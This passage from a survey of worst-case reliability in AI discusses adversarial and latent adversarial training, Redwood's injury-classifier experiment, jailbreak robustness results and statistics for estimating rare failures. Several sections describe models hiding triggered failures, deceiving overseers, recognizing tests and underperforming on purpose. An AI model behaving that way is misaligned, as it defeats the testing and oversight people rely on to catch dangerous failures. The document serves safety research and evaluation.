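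The example is contrived, but Hubinger points out that many conditions are easier to recognize than to produce. A model might behave differently once its input shows that the year is 2030, and an adversary would have to fake that evidence convincingly to trigger the change. Hubinger also gave the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the time, nobody could produce such a proof or be certain that one existed, so an adversary could not even have shown that a triggering input was possible.

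### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation in which the model would fail. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, and the adversary can write it without factoring the number.

Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. If the model would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should be able to find such a case easily. It should also be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because any model fails on those by definition.

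Hubinger removes the need for this restriction by taking into account how likely each situation is. The penalty for a model is

P(z) × P(unacceptable | z)

where z is the description that the adversary chooses. The first factor is the probability that an input in real use fits the description, and the second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. Suppose one input in 1,000 will contain the factors of RSA-2048 and the model misbehaves on 90% of those inputs. The penalty is 0.0009. A description that guarantees misbehavior but fits only one input in a billion gets a penalty of 0.000000001, so it hardly matters whether the adversary may use it.

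For any description, this product is at most the model's overall probability of unacceptable behavior, and it equals that probability only if the description covers every failure. If failures are spread evenly over ten unrelated situations, a description of one situation captures a tenth of the total. The adversary could cover all ten by writing "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", but that description would not help anyone estimate the probabilities.

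The penalty therefore estimates an average, the share of inputs in real use on which the model fails. Unlike an ordinary average-case objective, this estimate comes from reasoning about situations rather than sampling them, so it can include situations that have never occurred.

### Why the proposal depends on transparency

Somebody has to estimate the two probabilities. Hubinger assigns this to an "amplified" version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model for help. This overseer also plays the adversary and proposes the descriptions. Hubinger identifies four conditions for the oversight to work:

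- When the overseer judges unacceptable behavior to be very unlikely, it really is very unlikely.
- If the model is too likely to behave unacceptably, some description would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Developers can find a model that the overseer is able to confirm as safe.

Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. The overseer starts out uncertain, and an opaque model gives it no reason to become confident, so the model would receive a penalty even if it were perfectly safe. To avoid the penalty, a model must be transparent enough for the overseer to predict its behavior in situations that nobody can create. Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if developers can make models this transparent without losing much performance, and that it has little chance otherwise.

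Developers might inspect a finished model with better tools, reward it during training for being easy to inspect, or design it so that its knowledge of the world is separate from its goals. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, is skeptical of plans that rely on the last approach, because many kinds of intelligent system probably do not divide neatly into such parts.

Shah also has doubts about all three of Christiano's routes. An adversary with enough information might find every failure, but it would be hard to confirm that none were left. Verification needs a precise statement of what counts as acceptable, which nobody can write. A slow, trusted model could judge what is acceptable instead, but a proof might require orders of magnitude more judgments than training does. Shah thinks interpretability provides extra safety but no guarantee.

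Christiano replied that verification could take fewer resources than this if the requirements for acceptable behavior are easy to satisfy. For instance, there may be an acceptable model close to any given model, while the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity. Checking acceptability might then add little to the resources needed for training. Shah agreed that the objection does not always hold.

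On interpretability, Christiano argues that a model becomes intelligent only through training, so any part of it that could skillfully pursue a harmful goal must be active on the training data. Inspectors could look for that part there without knowing what would trigger the failure. Neither reply answers Shah's point about adversaries, since a search can stop finding failures long before it has found them all.

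Using the model to oversee itself also creates a risk that if the model becomes deceptive, the overseer may too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that developers still trust. If a problem appears, that version can search back through the saved models to find where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before that point.

The other problem is that training against the overseer's verdicts may teach a model to look acceptable instead of being acceptable. Hubinger answers that the verdicts have to be reliable only until a model becomes deceptive, which makes this ordinary overfitting. That answer requires the overseer to catch the earliest signs of deception, so it also depends on transparency.

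### Redwood's injury filter

The best-known early test of adversarial training for this purpose, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), used concrete inputs and human adversaries. A language model had to continue three sentences of fiction with a fourth that did not introduce an injury to any character. A second model, a classifier, filtered the sentences, and an injury that got past it counted as a "catastrophe".

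The researchers first trained the classifier on labelled story excerpts. They then added almost 19,000 examples from three rounds of attacks. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples in total, so differences between versions came from the content of the examples rather than the amount of data.

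The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples, but the story model could keep trying until a sentence passed, so these extra rejections mattered little. In the table, quality is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one, so 50% would mean no loss.

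| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Quality of filtered sentences | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find and did not reduce quality. However, it brought no improvement on the random sample, and the classifier already missed very few injuries before adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold. A story can continue harmlessly in many ways, so they caution that such a threshold might reduce quality more on other tasks. A medical question, for example, may have only one good answer.

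The experiment showed that a deliberate search can be far cheaper than random testing. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random samples would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. At the same hourly rate, a contractor without the tool could find one for about $12, so nearly all the saving came from the deliberate search rather than the tool.

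Redwood Research later said the tone of its enthusiastic first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, but it concluded that the project "fell well short of that target". After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

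Redwood offered several explanations. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers also updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Redwood suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. The classifier may also have been too small to learn enough from so few examples. With an ordinary 50% cutoff, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round as harmless, although most of them described injuries.

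Redwood did not take this result as proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have improved it. The task was also a poor model of the catastrophes that worry Christiano and Hubinger. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, which is an honest mistake by Hubinger's standard. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would reveal little about whether training can remove failures that require skill.

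More capable systems are not necessarily more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, notes that even game-playing systems with superhuman skill are highly vulnerable to adversaries, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case capability.

### Searching a model's activations

Latent adversarial training is a practical form of the relaxed approach. It searches for failures by changing a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between reading a prompt and producing a response. Searching for the exact text that causes a failure is slow because text is made of separate units. Activations can change by any small amount, so an algorithm can calculate which changes bring the model closer to failing and apply them.

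Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state the objective as

min_θ Σ max_δ loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first part of the network, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into a response. The adversary adds a change δ, whose size cannot exceed ε, and y is the response that developers want. The sum runs over the training examples. Training alternates between two loops:

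1. The inner loop holds the model fixed and adjusts δ in small steps to raise the loss. If δ grows larger than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit.
2. The outer loop holds δ fixed and updates the model's parameters θ so that it gives the desired response in spite of the change.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method as a comparison. In its setup, the inner loop takes 16 steps and changes the activations at four depths in the network, and the model trains for 500 steps in total.

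As a simplified example of the two loops, suppose a model refuses a request whenever 3h − 2 is above zero, where h is an internal measure of how harmful the request seems. A harmful request with h = 1 scores 1, so the model refuses. If ε is 0.5, the inner loop can lower h to 0.5, which makes the score −0.5, and the model complies. The outer loop might then change the rule to 3h − 1, which raises the score under attack to 0.5, and the model refuses again. But a harmless question with h = 0.4, which the model used to answer, now scores 0.2, so the model refuses it too. Developers usually include ordinary requests in the training to limit this side effect.

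Like a pseudo-input, the changed activations stand for any prompt that would produce them. In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary might not need the factors to switch on the model's internal signal that they are present. This works only if a change no larger than ε can switch on the signal, and a model could in theory compute the signal in such a scrambled way that no change that small would work.

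Some activations the adversary produces correspond to no possible prompt. Training on them may protect against failures that nobody has managed to trigger, but it can also target failures that could never happen. Raising ε, the limit on how far the adversary can change the activations, covers more possible failures, but if ε is large enough, the adversary can force almost any response from any model. Casper and colleagues found ε hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way.

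### Results with latent training

Casper and colleagues compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training on images and text. They measured how much each method improved the trade-off between performance on normal data and performance under attack. On images, latent training improved the trade-off 68% more across 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On text, using Redwood's injury data, the advantage was only about 1%.

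Results with the chat model Llama-2-7B were mixed. Latent training removed harmful text better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and about equally well with another. Which method worked better against planted triggers also depended on the dataset, and both methods made the triggers more entrenched in some settings. For the text tasks, ordinary adversarial training changed the numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, so these results do not show how latent training compares with a search for real prompts.

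In this early version, the adversary tries to prevent the desired response but does not aim for any particular bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a target in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training example combines a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The inner loop pushes the model toward the harmful answer, and the outer loop trains it to refuse anyway.

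The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B against five kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Compute is the number of passes through the model during training, relative to plain refusal training.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of the five attacks | 21.8% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Success rate of the strongest attack | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
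| Relative compute | – | 1 | 9 |

Both the average and the worst result improved, but the score on a test of general knowledge dropped slightly. The last column also includes adversarial training on the numerical representations of words, so latent training may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, although they described this as relatively difficult.

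The latent method's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it on Llama-2-7B with R2D2, which searches for actual text that causes failures. R2D2 used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training, while the latent method used nine times as much. The latent method did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. In practice, it took about 1/36 as many GPU hours, and each run finished in under 12 hours.

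### Making the search more varied

Recent work has tried to make latent training need less data and cover a wider range of failures. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that latent training can require more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Its method trains on statements about personality traits instead of harmful requests, and the paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a closely related method, in which an inner loop pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about itself and an outer loop trains it to keep disagreeing. Both methods rest on the assumption that a model that resists such pressure will also refuse harmful requests more reliably.

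In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods are too narrow because each inner loop produces only one change to the activations, which leads to one kind of bad response. Redwood's contractors caused a similar problem by repeating the same tricks. The paper's method learns many changes together and favors those with strong effects that differ from one another.

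The inner loop applies each change at an early layer of the network and measures the average shift it causes at a later layer, across a batch of harmful requests. These shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the inner loop maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. If two changes both cause shifts of length 1 in the same direction, the norm is about 1.41. If the shifts are at right angles, it is 2. The adversary therefore scores higher by finding a second kind of failure than by repeating the first. The outer loop trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the changes and to keep answering ordinary requests much as it did before.

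Chen and colleagues compared this method with targeted latent training and three other latent defenses, testing each on three models against seven kinds of jailbreak. The scores below measure how fully a model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| | Original model | Targeted latent training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven attacks | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
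| Qwen2.5-7B, worst attack | 49.9 | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, average of seven attacks | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, worst attack | 29.8 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B, average of seven attacks | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B, worst attack | 74.7 | 22.8 | 11.2 |

Targeted training worked less well against some attacks than the averages suggest. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the average score by more than half, but the score for requests disguised as code fell only from 22.3 to 19.2. The other three earlier defenses had almost the same weakness. Target-free training lowered that score to 8.3, though it made all three models refuse more harmless requests than before.

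Chen and colleagues then varied the adversary on Qwen2.5-7B and kept everything else the same. Training on refusals without an adversary gave the lowest training loss but the least robust model. A single targeted change helped somewhat. The 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as the full set of 512, which supports the idea that variety matters more than number.

The method also needs little data or computing power. The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, and the experiments generally ran on a single GPU. But the models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing activations in this way explores only a limited region around a model's normal states.

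Some researchers think using little compute is the wrong goal. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presented Stephen McAleer's view that alignment needs methods that scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Adversarial training was one of McAleer's candidates. Latent search has not yet been shown to scale in this way. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, eight times as many changes did not improve robustness further.

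## Whether rare failures can be measured

Developers can use a criterion to train a model or approve its release only if they can estimate that criterion. For rare failures, the main obstacle is the number of tests required. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

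A model can meet that target and still fail during testing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. If it fails once, the developer would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to reach the same conclusion.

### What a clean result proves

Safety benchmarks are usually too small to rule out rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. If the model received a million similar requests a day, it could fail on 5,700 of them.

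A test with no failures also gives no lower limit above zero for the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method then returns a lower bound of zero, so the model might fail once in 200 requests or never. A cruder method estimates the error as √(p(1 − p)/n), using the observed failure rate for p. With no observed failures, this estimate is zero, which wrongly implies that the test has established a failure rate of exactly zero. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, warn against such zero-width intervals, which are a particular danger with small samples.

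Kaur also calculates how much a result should change a developer's mind. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a model has a certain failure rate or only half that rate. The table shows how results on 520 prompts change the odds of the higher rate.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Odds fall by a factor of 14 | Odds fall by a factor of 7 |
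| 0.1% or 0.05% | Odds fall by a factor of 1.3 | Odds rise by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | Odds fall by a factor of 1.03 | Odds rise by a factor of 1.9 |

A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so seeing only one failure suggests that the rate is lower. At 0.01%, a run with no failures is likely whether the true rate is that high or lower, so it provides almost no evidence. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to measure common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even with 100,000 trials, a run with no failures can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

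Developers can make failures easier to measure by scoring more strictly, so that borderline responses count as failures too. But their number is a good guide to disasters only if models that produce more borderline responses also produce more disasters.

These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts 1,000 times each, for a total of 300,000 trials, and the model fails every time on one in every 1,000 prompts. There is a 74% chance that the 300 prompts include none of the failing ones, in which case the tester would see no failures even though the model's failure rate is 100 times the target. For failures of this kind, n is the number of prompts, 300, and the bound is 1%.

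Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated runs as independent but warns that shared server conditions could make them correlated and the error estimates too optimistic. Independence is harder to assume for agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the assumption fails when memory or tool use links one task to the next. For example, an agent that corrupts a file may fail every later task that uses it.

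### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many benchmarks collect only one response to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict from a single response with the majority verdict from 20 responses by Llama 3.1 8B. The two agreed for 92.5% of prompts, and using three responses raised agreement to 95%. Three responses may therefore be enough to classify a model's typical behavior, but a majority verdict still counts a prompt as safe when three of its 20 responses are harmful.

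In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for much rarer failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. They then used ordinary random sampling to collect 10,000 responses to each request, and a separate model judged which responses were harmful.

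| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when judged on their greedy answers. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen when each request was sampled fewer than about 1,000 times, but to more requests than Qwen when each was sampled more often. A developer who tested each request 100 times would therefore choose Llama, even though Qwen would be safer against attackers who ask thousands of times.

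The last column counts a request the same way whether the model answers it harmfully once or 9,000 times, so it shows how many requests can get a harmful answer but not how often they do. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge's actual error rate was probably much lower, because for 82% of Olmo's requests it flagged none of the 10,000 responses. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's responses.

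### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference. Let π be the policy under test, q a less safe version of it, and h(y) a function that equals 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate on prompt x, from k responses drawn from q, is

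(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ)·π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)

The fraction reduces the weight of responses that q gives more often than π does. Suppose π gives one harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and q gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it gets a weight of 0.0002. In 500 draws from q it appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million responses to be as accurate.

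The reduction in samples is much smaller in practice because harmful answers come in many wordings, and those likely under q may differ from those likely under π. The weights then vary widely, and a few responses can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They built q by activation steering, which finds the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and adds it to the activations while the model generates text. To keep q close to π, they mixed in some of π's own probabilities, so that q can produce any response that π can, and used the steered model only for the first few tokens and π for the rest. An automatic search set the steering strength and the size of both adjustments.

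The method could still miss a kind of failure that q rarely produces. Suppose half of π's harmful responses to a prompt are of a kind that q writes once in 10,000 draws. A sample of 500 draws from q would contain none of that kind 95% of the time, and the estimate would typically be half the true rate. Ordinary sampling is a limited check at the lowest rates, because when the harmful rate is 1 in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary responses contain only one harmful response on average. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside evaluators often can't use it.

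Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) raise a different concern in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*: deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even during testing. The risk is probably small when a model only writes text for a judge to read, but it is larger for an agent that can run commands.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also study small changes in wording. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 1 in 8 million and 28%. Even a very accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts.

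### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the model will behave on the worst of those queries from a small test that may show no failures. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, a single response will usually look fine, but the probability still measures the risk of failure.

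The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least that high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

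The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. For many distributions, the highest values approximately follow a straight line on a suitable scale.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If that trend continues, one query in 10,000 has an exponent of at least about −2.67, or a probability of 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 has at least −1.78, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably find no failures, but under this forecast a larger deployment will include queries that fail regularly.

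Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 others, 86% were.

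The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. But the straight-line forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may have mattered little in practice, because the probabilities were often tiny.

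The probabilities were tiny partly because most of the tests measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. A real answer could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. There, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

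Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly divided 7,725 rewritten requests into a test set and a larger deployment set, and reliably predicted the worst risk in the deployment set from the test set. However, a random division puts rewrites of the same request in both sets, so the deployment requests closely resembled requests in the test set.

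### When use differs from the test

The forecasting method extrapolates to a larger number of queries, but it assumes that they come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that developers can approximate the distribution of real queries with past queries or a small public trial, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model.

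Even when test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, the test may be too small to include every important kind of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 belongs to an unusual kind that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, while 90,000 real queries would contain about 18. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, and a line fitted to those scores cannot predict the failures.

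Something similar seems to happen with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They based the risk score on the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, they randomly split a set of prompts into 250 for the test and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it shows that a random sample from the right distribution doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

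Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error in the forecast. Random noise in the highest test scores tends to make it too high. If the true tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare, risky kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low. The last two depend on the model, so they propose training the model to fail more predictably.

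One training method repeatedly divides a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, makes a forecast from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming riskier, so the method allows only changes that lower risk scores. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the forecast's average squared error on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60. Worst-case risk fell about as much as it did when the researchers trained directly against risk. The method has worked on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, but results could differ for frontier models.

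### Succeeding on every attempt

On ordinary tasks, a rare failure may be a wrong answer to an easy question. Benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is useful when someone can check the answers and keep the right one. The chance that all k attempts succeed is more relevant when people act on whatever answer they get.

A model's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability s, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k, and all k succeed with probability s^k. With s = 0.9 and k = 5, these probabilities are 99.999% and 59%. A model that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but both of its figures, averaged over tasks, are 90%.

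In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 100 recent programming problems. With one of two prompt templates, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of attempts but solved only 36% of problems on all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8% of attempts but solved 43% of problems on all five runs. If Gemini had had a 53.8% chance of passing each attempt, whatever the problem, it would have solved fewer than 5% of problems on all five runs. Most of its successes were on problems it solved every time.

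The top five models on Humanity's First Exam were nearly perfect on a single try but averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The researchers favored questions that some model had already failed and kept only those on which reviewers thought a failure would look absurd, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use. The benchmark is also too small to measure rare failures. It has 136 families of questions, so by the 3/n rule, even a perfect score would show only that a model fails on fewer than about 2% of such families.

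In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) study much rarer errors. "Five nines" means succeeding 99.999% of the time. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million samples. That is far more than the 300,000 failure-free trials needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, because a precise estimate requires seeing many failures.

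To generate enough tests, researchers turned grade-school math problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, producing about 100,000 versions of each problem. They took the majority answer from several attempts at each version, so an occasional slip didn't count as a failure. The remaining failures were surprisingly concentrated. In one template about colored balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

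The researchers used this pattern to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method starts by choosing names and numbers at random, then makes those that appear in failures more likely to be chosen, and repeats this ten times. It corrects the final estimate with the same kind of weights that Angell and colleagues use. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. For other combinations of model and template, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to a factor of about 17, and was generally largest where failures were rare and concentrated.

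On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three would probably have scored perfectly on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions. But the models are small, and majority voting hides errors that a user who asks once would see. The approach also requires generating many versions of a task and checking every answer automatically, which is much harder for medical advice than for arithmetic.

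### Finding the worst input

Adversarial search looks for an input that makes the model fail. A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behavior, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, because the search selects for unusual inputs. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common ones by searching among the wrong inputs or by getting stuck on inputs that are only moderately bad.

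The time needed to find a failure and the failure rate on a random sample can change independently. When Ziegler and colleagues adversarially trained their injury filter, contractors took twice as long to find a failure, but the number of injuries missed in a random sample stayed the same. Search time is the better guide if attackers will choose the inputs, and the random sample is better if the inputs will come from ordinary stories. However, the sample had only two misses in 2,447, too few to detect even a halving of the rate.

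An unsuccessful search for failures can be strong evidence of safety, depending on how well the search distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

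Kaur's percentages are hypothetical. To estimate them for a real attack, developers would need to try the attack on models they already knew to be safe or unsafe. That might work for familiar jailbreaks, but developers have no such models for failures that no one has discovered yet.

### When a model recognizes the test

All these estimates are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model detects that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, the results all depend on that strategy, and more tests provide much less evidence than the 3/n rule suggests.

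Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides its failures during tests, a 45% chance that it is safe, and a 45% chance that it fails openly. If the model passes enough tests, the developer can rule out open failure. But a model that hides its failures passes every test, just as a safe one does, so the probability that the model is hiding failures rises to 18%. Running 300 million tests instead of 300,000 would not lower it.

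Importance sampling estimates how the model would respond to the test prompt. If the model recognizes the prompt as a test, the estimated failure rate can be accurate for the test but far too low for real use. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities have the same weakness. A search that finds a failure still proves that the model is unsafe, but a model that recognizes the search may not fail during it.

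Testing on real queries makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities after release to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Developers can replay a chatbot's recorded conversation word for word, so nothing in the input reveals the test. Agents that send emails or change files are harder to test this way, because those actions can't be safely repeated. Developers have to simulate the effects, and the simulation may reveal the test.

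## How much helpfulness worst-case training costs

A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, so a worst-case objective needs some way to preserve helpfulness. How much helpfulness the model must lose in training depends mainly on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### When it pays to refuse

Suppose a refusal scores 0, a helpful answer to a harmless request scores 8, and an answer to a harmful request scores −50. If the model assigns probability p to a request being harmful, answering has an expected score of 8(1 − p) − 50p, or 8 − 58p. Maximizing the average score therefore means answering when p is below 8/58, about 14%. Under a strict worst-case rule, the model refuses whenever p is above zero. Since it can almost never be certain that a request is harmless, it would refuse nearly everything.

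CVaR gives a threshold between these two. If developers calculate it separately for each request, answering scores 8 − 58p/α when p is at most α, so the threshold is 14% of α. At α = 0.1, the model refuses once p exceeds 1.4%.

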